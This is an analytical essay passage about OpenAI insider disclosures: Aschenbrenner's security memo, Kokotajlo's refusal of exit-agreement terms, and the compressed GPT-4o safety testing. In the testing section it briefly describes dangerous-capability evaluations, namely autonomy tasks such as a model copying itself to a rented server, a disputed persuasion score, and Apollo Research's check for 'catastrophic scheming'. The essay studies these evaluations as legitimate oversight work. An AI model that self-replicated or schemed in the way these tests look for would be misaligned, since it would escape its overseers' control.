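A company doesn't usually accept this much inconvenience unless it thinks its earlier protections were too weak for current threats. That gives Aschenbrenner's account some support, but OpenAI's security needs had also grown. By 2025 it had more employees, more valuable models and a valuation of about $300 billion, so controls that were adequate in 2023 might no longer have been enough.

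The threat that most alarmed OpenAI in 2025 also differed from the one in the memo. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, of using OpenAI's models to develop competing ones through "distillation", training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. DeepSeek had not commented. A rival can distill a model as a customer, by asking it many questions, without breaking into the company. Fingerprint scanners and offline computers protect weights and research methods but don't prevent distillation.

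Other security problems at OpenAI have even less to do with the memo. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had patched a ChatGPT app to encrypt users' conversations, a matter of customers' privacy. Most of the 2026 incidents concern what the models might do. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some internal activities with a new model because of the cyber threat it might pose, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The staff emails from the same year about poor monitoring during tests concern a similar problem. A company can guard its weights well and still fail to control a model during testing, or the reverse.

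These incidents make theft more worrying than it was in 2023. If OpenAI thinks a model is dangerous enough to restrict its own staff's use of it, a hostile government that stole the weights could do considerable damage. The reports at least partly confirm the memo's claim about research secrets, but none of them describes a theft of OpenAI's weights, so the claim about weights remains plausible but unproven.

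### What changed, and how much of it came from the memo?

The only effect Aschenbrenner himself attributes to the memo is that directors questioned management about security, and his "apparently" shows that he knew this second-hand. One would hope a board would respond to such a memo this way, but nobody has said publicly what the directors asked or whether managers did anything as a result.

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. The appointment came less than two weeks after Aschenbrenner's interview appeared. Companies normally take longer than that to recruit a director, so the interview probably didn't cause it. The memo could have influenced the board earlier, but by June four of the six directors of November 2023 had left the board, and OpenAI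 has not mentioned the memo as a reason for the appointment.

The link between the memo and the stricter access rules is also weak. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that the tightening had been under way since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing heavily in security to lead the industry, and denied that it was responding to any particular incident, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The memo may have made some managers more willing to accept such measures, but OpenAI would very likely have adopted them anyway.

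Aschenbrenner reached a much larger audience after he left. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI could arrive within a few years and that the United States had to take security and competition with China more seriously. According to Goldman, technology investors, policymakers and national security officials shared it, and Ivanka Trump praised it. The national security law publication Lawfare ran a long rebuttal warning that governments could use a belief in imminent superintelligence to justify almost anything.

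The essay was mostly analysis rather than disclosure. An AI governance expert told Goldman that it presented ideas already common inside the leading companies unusually well. Its security arguments overlap with the memo's, but he could have written it without sending the directors a memo. The dismissal probably mattered more, because it left him free to publish. OpenAI had offered him nearly $1 million in unvested equity, but he turned it down because he would not sign the exit papers.

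Some safety researchers said his essay encouraged the race between the United States and China that they feared, and Aaronson worried that officials who wanted faster AI development would use it to push for that. These objections to his policy recommendations have no bearing on whether he should have warned the board.

### The fund and his motives

Soon after the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest based on the essay's forecasts. Its first backers included Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison, and they and others put in a reported $225 million. CNBC's sources said its assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026. Then AI stocks fell, lenders demanded money, and the fund had to sell its publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, leaving about $10 billion. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots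 Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that about $5 billion of what remained was in Anthropic and that he was considering borrowing to invest again.

The fund is a reason to be suspicious of his public statements from June 2024 onwards. The story of a young researcher fired for being right about security was good publicity for an investor selling his foresight. He launched the fund so quickly that some former colleagues suspected he had begun planning it while still at OpenAI. If they were right, giving up $1 million in equity was a smaller sacrifice than it looked, because keeping it would have meant promising never to criticise OpenAI when he was about to make a living from his opinions on AI companies.

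Money seems a much less plausible motive for the memo. He sent it privately in 2023, when it could bring him no publicity and was likely to annoy the people who decided his pay. The suspicion about his planning comes from the timing of the fund's launch, and Goldman's sources offered no evidence that he had a fund in mind that early. The fund's huge gains and losses also have nothing to do with whether OpenAI's systems were secure in 2023.

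### Was he right to share them?

Aschenbrenner was justified in sending the security memo to the board. He had gone to managers first, and he went to the directors only after an incident gave him new reason to worry. He kept the details inside the company, so there was little risk of helping thieves. The unilateralist's curse is hardly a concern either, because the directors could weigh his opinion against management's. If he had exaggerated, the main harm would have been some unnecessary questions.

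Patel raised the best objection, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. Companies need some limits on this, since directors cannot investigate every complaint. But the possible theft of OpenAI's most valuable technology was plainly important enough for the board, and the charity's directors had a duty to supervise how managers handled it. If HR warned him merely for writing to the board, that was a serious mistake. Other employees would have learned that it was unsafe to take a concern to the board, and would have been more likely to go to a reporter instead.

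Sharing the preparedness document was fairly minor, but it is harder to defend. Aschenbrenner was asking for comments rather than exposing a danger, so he cannot appeal to the public interest in the same way. He removed what he thought was sensitive, and if colleagues routinely consulted outsiders like this, he had reason to think it was allowed. But he does not claim that anyone cleared the document, and because he was urging OpenAI to guard its secrets better, he had more reason than most to ask first. OpenAI has continued to dismiss staff over such questions, including three safety researchers in October 2026 who dispute its account.

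If the document was as he describes it, sharing it warranted a reminder of the rules or at most a warning. Dismissal would be easier to justify if the investigators had found something worse, but then OpenAI would have had little reason to give him such a weak example when he asked what he had leaked.

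## What did Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign change?

Within a week of the terms becoming public in May 2024, OpenAI stopped asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it and released most of the former employees who had already promised. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign contributed to this, as did former employees who gave a reporter the contracts and current staff who questioned executives about them. He had refused openly and explained what he expected it to cost him, at a time when the agreement barred anyone who had signed it from mentioning that it existed.

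### How the exit terms worked

OpenAI spread the terms over several documents, and leavers usually saw the strictest one last. Piper's second report for Vox described three of them.

| Document | Main terms | Signed for OpenAI by |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity, 10 April 2023 | Leavers lose vested units unless they sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI may cancel the units of anyone it dismisses and decides who can join a tender offer. | Altman |
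| Separation letter | Leavers must sign the release within 60 days to keep their units. | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| The release | Leavers may never criticise OpenAI or reveal the terms of the agreement. | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

The release offered departing employees no new money. A contract normally needs "consideration", something each side gives the other, and OpenAI's was letting them keep equity they had already earned.

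*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from mid-2024, quotes the agreement's main clauses. Departing employees agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and not to make derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke these promises would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. In principle, a critical blog post could leave a former employee owing more than everything they had. According to the post, another clause forbade anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, replied that this clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. Even on Hilton's reading, the reputation clause covers a great deal of ordinary criticism.

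Some people had much less than 60 days to find a lawyer and make a decision that could cost them millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, OpenAI insisted on the original deadline. OpenAI told another, who had asked for two weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that it was "just doing things by the book".

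After one former employee declined the first agreement and got legal advice, OpenAI changed its threat. He might keep his units, but unless he signed, he could not join future tender offers or any other sale the company arranged. This threat was in some ways more effective, because OpenAI could carry it out while truthfully saying it had never taken back anyone's equity. Even former staff who have no dispute with OpenAI depend on it to sell their units. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former researcher who had just started a company and was trying not to think about his locked-up OpenAI equity.

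### Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He came to believe there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a June 2024 *New York Times* report reprinted by the NZ Herald. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", by which he meant putting more staff time and money into reducing risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready".

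Kokotajlo told the *Times* that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. A profile in TIME put it at about $2 million. In comments on a forum post by simeon_c, he estimated that it was "about 85% of my family's net worth at least", and confirmed that this meant the family would keep only the other 15%. If the equity was worth $1.7 million, refusing to sign would reduce the family's wealth from about $2 million to $300,000. By TIME's figure, they would have about $350,000 left.

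These estimates are rough, since Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the units, and they may understate what he was risking. If his $1.7 million figure was based on the $86 billion valuation of early 2024, the same units would have been worth nearly $6 million at OpenAI's 2025 valuation of about $300 billion, ignoring any dilution from new shares.

Kokotajlo got rather little in return for refusing to sign. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he kept only the freedom to criticise OpenAI without revealing its secrets. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

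One commenter asked whether the sacrifice was worth it, assuming Kokotajlo would otherwise have donated the money to good causes. Another replied that a promise never to criticise a leading AI company should disqualify someone from most leadership and policy jobs in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of getting such a job. That seems a strong argument for someone in his position, though an engineer who planned to leave the field would have had much less use for the freedom to criticise OpenAI. Kokotajlo himself said he did not know whether it was worth it.

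Later resignations have been easier to afford. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a researcher named Coxon who left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He gave up pay he had not yet earned, and still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Aschenbrenner also turned down unvested equity, whereas Kokotajlo expected to lose pay he had already earned at OpenAI.

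### From a forum comment to a notice to former staff

Readers could not tell from Kokotajlo's comments alone how the terms worked, and they needed the contracts to find out. One reader assumed that he had lost only unvested equity, which people normally forfeit when they leave a job. Another guessed that OpenAI tied the sale of vested units to an exit agreement, but was "really not confident".

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported on 17 May that she had seen the exit agreement and that Kokotajlo had confirmed giving up a large sum to leave without signing it. The article appeared in the week that Sutskever and Leike resigned, when many people were wondering why former employees said so little. Piper thought the agreement was a "very clear reason", and it probably does explain much of the silence. But Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to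 safety that same day, before the company had released anyone from the agreement. He may not have signed yet, or he may have thought OpenAI would not dare to act against him.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

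On 18 May, Altman apologised on social media. He wrote that the team had been fixing the exit papers for about a month and that former employees who were worried about an old agreement could contact him. Vox published its second report, with the documents, on 22 May. That day, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also announced on 22 May that it would remove the ban on criticism from its standard papers and release former employees from it. It wrote to them on 23 May.

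If Altman was right that the work had already begun, OpenAI might have corrected the papers for future departing employees anyway. The general release of former staff looks much more like a result of the publicity. Altman did not offer it on 18 May, and the company announced it four days later, after Piper asked about documents with Altman's signature on them.

Kokotajlo's share of the credit is harder to judge. Piper did not name her sources for the documents, who might have provided them even without him. But most of them had presumably signed and could not safely speak under their own names. Kokotajlo could, so readers were able to consider a named person's decision as well as the contract's text.

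### Did Altman know?

Altman wrote on 18 May that "our previous exit docs" had included a provision about cancelling equity. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox then reported that the incorporation documents contained such a provision and that all three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested he did know.

The signatures prove that Altman, as chief executive, approved a document that let OpenAI cancel vested units, only 13 months before the apology. He was therefore responsible for the clause whether or not he had read it. The signatures do not prove that he had read it, since chief executives often sign long documents prepared by lawyers without studying every page.

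The incorporation documents also don't prove that Altman knew how OpenAI was using the clause. They required a "general release", but the lifelong ban on criticism was in a separate agreement that Lightcap signed. Altman could have known that departing employees had to waive legal claims without knowing that they also had to promise not to criticize OpenAI. Vox reported no email or meeting in which he discussed the policy. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge.

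The evidence against Kwon is stronger. His signature was on the letter that plainly told departing employees they had to sign a release to keep their units. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. It is hard to believe that the official responsible for the papers had never noticed their central condition, although someone may have added his signature to a template.

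Kwon's account is also damaging because it implies a delay. If the team found the problem in about April, OpenAI had several weeks to tell former employees that their equity was safe, but it promised this publicly only after Piper's first article. Kokotajlo had also refused to sign in April, so his refusal might have drawn the team's attention to the clause, but Kwon did not explain how they found it.

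Altman was at least careless about a policy that affected nearly everyone who left his company. No one has proven that he also lied about it. The accusations that he misled the board make it somewhat easier to believe that he did, but three signatures alone would be weak evidence of a lie.

### Who was released, and who kept their equity?

In the notice, OpenAI told former employees that "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", it had not cancelled their vested units and would not. It also promised not to enforce other bans on criticism or on recruiting its staff, as CNBC (2024) reported. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose most of his family's wealth by not signing, but the notice covered him as well. He confirmed that he still had his equity, so he had lost nothing, at least on paper.

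OpenAI did not release former employees from "mutual" agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. This has some logic, since OpenAI would otherwise have to stay silent about people who were free to criticise it. But senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they also know the most. Because of this exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering only "a majority" of past employees.

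The promise about equity was also incomplete. Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised to let people sell their units regardless of what they signed or said. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. The following month, OpenAI promised equal treatment in share sales.

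*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 former employees might have signed the non-disparagement agreement, and in mid-2024 it counted only five who had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The first figure includes everyone who may have received the agreement, so the number who signed could be a good deal lower. The second is a poor measure of how many people OpenAI released, because most had little reason to announce it and some were unsure whether they were allowed to. One former employee, who had left before the equity threats began, explained that OpenAI's email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning it, and asked the company for permission before saying anything in public.

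OpenAI told some people that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and released others only from particular clauses. Another former employee noted that the original contract could be changed only in a document that both sides signed, which made the legal status of an email unclear. Still, most former staff were probably free to criticise the company by the summer, because OpenAI would have gained little by announcing a general release and secretly withholding it from many people, any of whom could have told a reporter.

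The post named its "canaries" after statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If a company receives such a demand, it removes the statement, and readers can infer what happened. The post asked former employees to say publicly if they were free to speak, so that the silence of the others would be more informative. It raised particular concern about people who had moved to government AI institutes and to organisations that test models, since they might have to judge a company they had promised not to criticise.

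A commenter objected that people in such jobs already avoid criticising particular companies to appear neutral. Another replied that this made a hidden financial reason for silence more serious. The second argument is better, because an evaluator who chooses to stay neutral can still speak when something goes badly wrong. But several people on the original list had never signed. Secrecy about the agreement had brought suspicion on them too, and the post had to remove their names.

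### Anthropic's agreements

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged on the same forum that his company had used nondisparagement terms too. Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said the company had never tied them to vested equity. He said it had since recognised that using them routinely conflicted with its mission, and had been removing them since 1 June. Anyone who had signed them would be allowed to say so.

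The difference over equity matters because severance is normally an extra payment offered when someone leaves, so a person who refuses the terms gives up new money rather than past earnings. This puts much less pressure on them to sign than OpenAI's terms did. But a secret promise not to criticise Anthropic has much the same effect on outsiders, whatever the company paid for it.

McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A critic replied that this was apparently "a straightforward lie", because the agreements the critic had seen plainly forbade any mention of the clause. In a follow-up on *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements of this kind. He said that everyone was now free to disclose them, but that the company would continue to honour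 its obligations under mutual agreements, which was nearly the same exception OpenAI had made.

Anthropic began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff. McCandlish did not cite OpenAI's troubles as the reason, but the timing makes it very likely that they at least prompted the review. If so, the exposure of OpenAI's contracts also changed the practice of a company where Kokotajlo had never worked.

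### Were the terms ordinary, or unenforceable?

Companies often ask departing employees not to criticise them, as Anthropic's default severance terms did, and they can have decent reasons, such as ending a dispute without a long public argument. But Kokotajlo and Piper objected to more than the non-criticism clause. OpenAI also made it lifelong, banned people from mentioning it and threatened to take back vested equity, which they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this threat was "egregious and unusual".

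Another objection is that the agreement may have been unenforceable. When they joined, employees had promised only to sign a general release, and a court might well have refused to treat that as a promise to sign whatever agreement OpenAI later presented. It might also have found that OpenAI gave departing employees nothing in return for their silence, since they already owned their units. OpenAI could have argued that the units had been conditional on a release from the start. A former employee who now works at METR, which evaluates AI models, had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

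Even an unenforceable threat can work. A departing employee with a week to decide could not easily find out that the contract was weak, and could not ask former colleagues who had signed. OpenAI also didn't need to win a lawsuit to put pressure on anyone. It could leave a person out of the next tender offer, and that person would have to sue, probably at great expense, to recover money they had counted on.

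The former employee at METR described a smaller effect. They said that fear of a financial penalty had never influenced their decisions, and that they had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But signing had "probably had some effect", because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps promises. They thought that confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over collaborators and former colleagues, and researchers' wish to remain neutral did more to discourage criticism.

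This is one person's experience, and they had less to lose than most because they had sold their equity the year before. But it suggests that the exit agreement was not the only thing keeping hundreds of people quiet. Even after OpenAI withdrew it, former employees still could not reveal the internal facts that might have persuaded anyone, so the open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in June 2024 asked for more than an end to nondisparagement agreements.

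### A disclosure without a technical secret

Kokotajlo's case does better on the five tests than most disclosures, largely because it concerned a contract. Anyone who read the documents could verify the threat to vested equity. His only mistake was expecting OpenAI to carry out the threat, and the company's letters gave him good reason to expect that.

He had also raised his safety concerns with Altman before leaving. There is no public record that he complained to the board about the exit terms. Failing to do so would count against someone who had leaked a confidential document, but any employee can decide alone not to sign a new contract, and he did not need to exhaust other channels first.

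Avoiding harmful disclosures was also easy, because people could publish the agreement's full text without helping anyone steal or build a model. OpenAI was embarrassed and lost a means of controlling former staff, but neither harmed the public.

If Kokotajlo had misjudged the value of being free to speak, he and his family would have borne nearly all the loss, so the unilateralist's curse is a weak objection to his refusal. The people who passed the contracts to Vox may have broken their own agreements, but the documents they revealed were no more dangerous than his refusal. The history of the terms suggests that too few people had spoken. Hundreds of former employees may have known about them, and with that many potential leakers, the curse would make an early disclosure likely. Yet the equity threat, which dated from 2019, stayed out of the press for about five years.

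Kokotajlo later used his freedom to make claims that were harder to check. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, which he had heard from someone else. A Microsoft spokesperson at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Later that month Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, as Kevin Roose of the *Times* reported. Readers could not verify Kokotajlo's claim until Microsoft changed its answer, whereas they could check his claim about the exit terms against the contracts.

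## Was GPT-4o's safety testing rushed, and did it matter?

OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o in about a week in spring 2024, to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. A member of the team responsible for the tests admitted that the schedule had been too tight. The published results suggest that the model could not do the most dangerous things it was tested for, so the hurry probably had no catastrophic consequences. Families who have sued OpenAI over deaths cite the same week of testing, but the tests were not designed to find the kind of harm the families describe.

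### What the *Washington Post* reported

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new version of the model behind ChatGPT that could handle images and speech as well as text. On 12 July, the *Washington Post* reported that some members of the company's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing procedure to meet the launch date. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

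According to the article, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. Before testing began, OpenAI invited staff to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the product. One source said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

Many employees still expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI was treating the procedure as an afterthought on its first big chance to use it. Nobody in the article said the company had released a model it knew to be dangerous.

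Some details changed as other outlets repeated the story. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024), published the same day, attributed the revelations to members of the safety team. The *Post* had said only that its sources were familiar with the matter, so some may have worked in other departments.

Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the *Post* that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the paper anonymously that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". He also said, "This (was) just not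 the best way to do it."

These answers are compatible if Held meant that the team skipped no tests. The representative's concession is the best evidence in the article because he was defending the company and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

He also said that in April he had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The party looks less reckless in this light, because the company expected to have a launch to celebrate in May whatever the results. But the plan also shows how firmly its leaders had fixed the launch date, and it could help only if a week was long enough for the testers to notice a problem.

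Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave further details in a Fortune article, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One of their sources said that the testing period was nine days and that people had worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. Safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from the AI products that Google was due to present on 14 May.

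OpenAI denied this and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. That is hard to believe, given that the launch came one day before a rival's. The difference between nine days and a week matters little, since the two accounts may use different starting points.

The *Post*'s sources had a fairly good case for talking to a reporter. Employees had already complained inside the company without getting more time. The sources described a schedule and a party, details that could embarrass OpenAI but not help anyone misuse the model. By July GPT-4o had already launched, so the sources could influence only later launches.

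### What the rules required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), then in force, covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which includes a model's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without human help. OpenAI defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or death or severe harm to many people.

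The preparedness team had to score a model as low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. The version without safeguards was meant to be the worst case the team could produce, such as a copy specially trained for the misuse in question. OpenAI could release a model only if its scores with safeguards were medium or below, and could continue developing it only if those scores were high or below.

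The framework called for tests before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. It set no minimum period for the tests and didn't specify how much time the Safety Advisory Group should get to study the results. The preparedness team had warned the group that it would have little time to do this for GPT-4o.

So a week of testing broke no explicit rule, but launching before the testing was complete may have. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its testing when GPT-4o launched, and that the safety team's "preliminary assessment" was that the model was safe. The framework made release depend on a score but did not specify whether a provisional score was enough. A strict reader would say that a company does not have a score until it has checked it. OpenAI could reply that its scorecard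 is always provisional because it is continually updated.

The *Post* also quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who said outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies followed their own policies. In the framework, OpenAI did promise independent audits of the test results, but it left the timing to its Safety Advisory Group, leaders and board.

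### What a week allows and rules out

OpenAI published its safety test results on 8 August, twelve weeks after the launch and four weeks after the *Post*'s story. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model's risk as low in every category except persuasion, which it rates as medium.

| Risk | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 172 hacking puzzles, ten attempts at each | Solved 19% at high-school level, 0% at college level and 1% at professional level |
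| Biological weapons | Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse | Low |
| Persuasion by text | Articles and chatbots compared with professional human writing on political topics | More persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall |
| Persuasion by voice | Audio clips and conversations compared with human ones, with more than 3,800 participants | 78% of the human effect for clips and 65% for conversations |
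| Autonomy | 100 attempts at tasks such as setting up a copy of a language model on a rented server | No complete success |

A week is enough time for much of this testing. A company with enough computers can run thousands of attempts at hacking puzzles at once. Studies with people take longer to arrange, but the preparedness team had started practice runs a few weeks earlier and had human evaluators ready in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

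Other work takes more than a week however many people do it. The voice study surveyed participants again a week after they heard the clips, so OpenAI must have started it before the final week or finished it afterwards. The company launched GPT-4o with text output first, which left more time to test speech. A week also leaves little time to repeat an experiment that gave a surprising result, invent a better way to draw out a hidden ability, or build and test a safeguard.

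Small samples are a related problem. GPT-4o failed all ten trials of some machine-learning tasks, but a model that succeeds at such a task one time in five would still fail ten trials in a row about 11% of the time. More trials would have helped, as would more time to find out why the model was failing.

OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4o extended beyond that week. More than 100 outside "red teamers", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tested versions of it from early March until late June, six weeks after the launch. The system card also says that the preparedness team tested the model throughout its development, with "a final sweep before model launch". This fits the representative's remark that his team had already checked an earlier version. The week reported by the *Post* was probably spent testing the nearly finished model.

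Two independent groups examined GPT-4o only after its text version was public. METR gave it 86 longer tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, thought the model was unlikely to be capable of "catastrophic scheming". These findings support the employees who had expected GPT-4o to pass.

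GPT-4o's hacking and autonomy results were so far below the danger line that another month of testing would probably not have changed the scores. Extra time is most useful when a result is close to a boundary, as the persuasion result was.

### Was GPT-4o too persuasive?

On the framework's persuasion scale, a model scored low if its output was about as convincing as a poor article, and medium if it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. To score high, it had to match a "country-wide change agent", someone who could sway a national election.

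OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's text had "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk for persuasion, by thresholds it had set in advance. The model did better than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons, which is not very impressive. If it had been as persuasive as they were, and OpenAI was comparing simple averages, it should have come out ahead in about six by chance.

One source gave Kahn and colleagues a different account, saying that after the launch, an OpenAI safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion. The researcher reportedly told colleagues that the true score might be high, which would have barred a release without further safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported parts of the timeline, and *Fortune* said multiple sources had confirmed them.

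OpenAI did not deny that later tests had produced higher scores, but said that a flaw in the testing method had caused them and that they did not reflect the model's real risk. Both sides therefore agree that at least one later test gave a worse result, but disagree about whether that result was accurate.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because a model that barely matched human writers in one study is unlikely to be as influential as a national political leader in another. But OpenAI did not tell Fortune what the flaw was, and a company can always find a reason to discard only the results it dislikes. The system card mentions no higher score. That omission is innocent if the researcher raised the concern after August, but if the concern had been raised by then, OpenAI should have reported the test and explained why it was wrong.

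In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024), OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, and that this affirmed its confidence in the risk assessment. This is reasonable evidence that the model did not help anyone cause an obvious disaster. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion, because people who have been talked into a false belief don't usually report it. It also can't show that the testing was careful, because a model can turn out to be safe even if its testing was rushed.

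The reporting shows that OpenAI launched GPT-4o before some checks were finished, and that a later result gave at least one researcher reason to doubt the published score. It does not show that GPT-4o was a high-risk model.

### Leike's resignation and the missing computing power

Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned within days of the launch. He explained why on social media on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

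The *Post* cited Leike's statement alongside its account of the tests, but the statement is only indirect support. Leike's team studied how to control future systems, a different team tested GPT-4o, and his quoted remarks did not mention the tests. The *Post* also quoted William Saunders, a former research engineer who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before product launches. Saunders had left in February, so he was describing earlier launches. Campbell, who worked on another safety team, testified in 2026 that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization" over time, according to NeuronFeed. Their accounts make it more believable that managers prioritized the launch date in May 2024, although none of the three witnessed the week of testing.

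Leike complained more specifically that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning time on the specialised chips that AI research requires. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of computing budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Five said the problem grew worse after the board tried to remove Altman, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another said it had existed from the start.

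The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said nobody told the team whether a fifth over four years meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, too early to test the third reading, which was the most generous to the company.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023, and the company kept buying more. Once the total had quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of it. This makes the company's refusal to give the team even that much harder to excuse.

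Senators asked OpenAI about the pledge in a letter that cited the *Post*'s account. In August 2024, after the letter, OpenAI said the promise had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. According to VentureBeat, Altman had already restated it as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety research. On this reading, OpenAI could count the tests of GPT-4o towards the total. But the company made the promise when it announced the Superalignment team, as a sign of how seriously it took that team's problem. Most readers would have thought the team would get the computing power, and the team evidently thought so too.

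### Did practice change?

Held told the *Post* that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. The preparedness representative said his team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it" and had agreed afterwards, "Let's not do it again." He said this before the article appeared, so some of the pressure for change came from the testers rather than the publicity.

The board's Safety and Security Committee also came before the *Post*'s article. OpenAI announced it on 28 May 2024, and its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported. The announcement followed the resignations of Sutskever and Leike and the end of their team, which are much likelier causes than the article. The article could still have influenced the review, which was half finished when the *Post* published it. In September OpenAI said that the committee would become an independent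 body of directors, without Altman, with the power to delay a release.

OpenAI's next major launch, a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, may also have been rushed. Kahn and colleagues reported in Fortune that many staff thought o1 was not ready, and that Altman pushed for the release partly to impress investors. According to one source, the team that refines a model's answers was still working on o1 after the launch, though OpenAI normally finished that step beforehand. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board's committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". They had better access to the results than Fortune did, but they were also defending a decision they were supposed to supervise. Much of the staff's complaint was about whether o1 worked well enough as a product, rather than about catastrophic risk.

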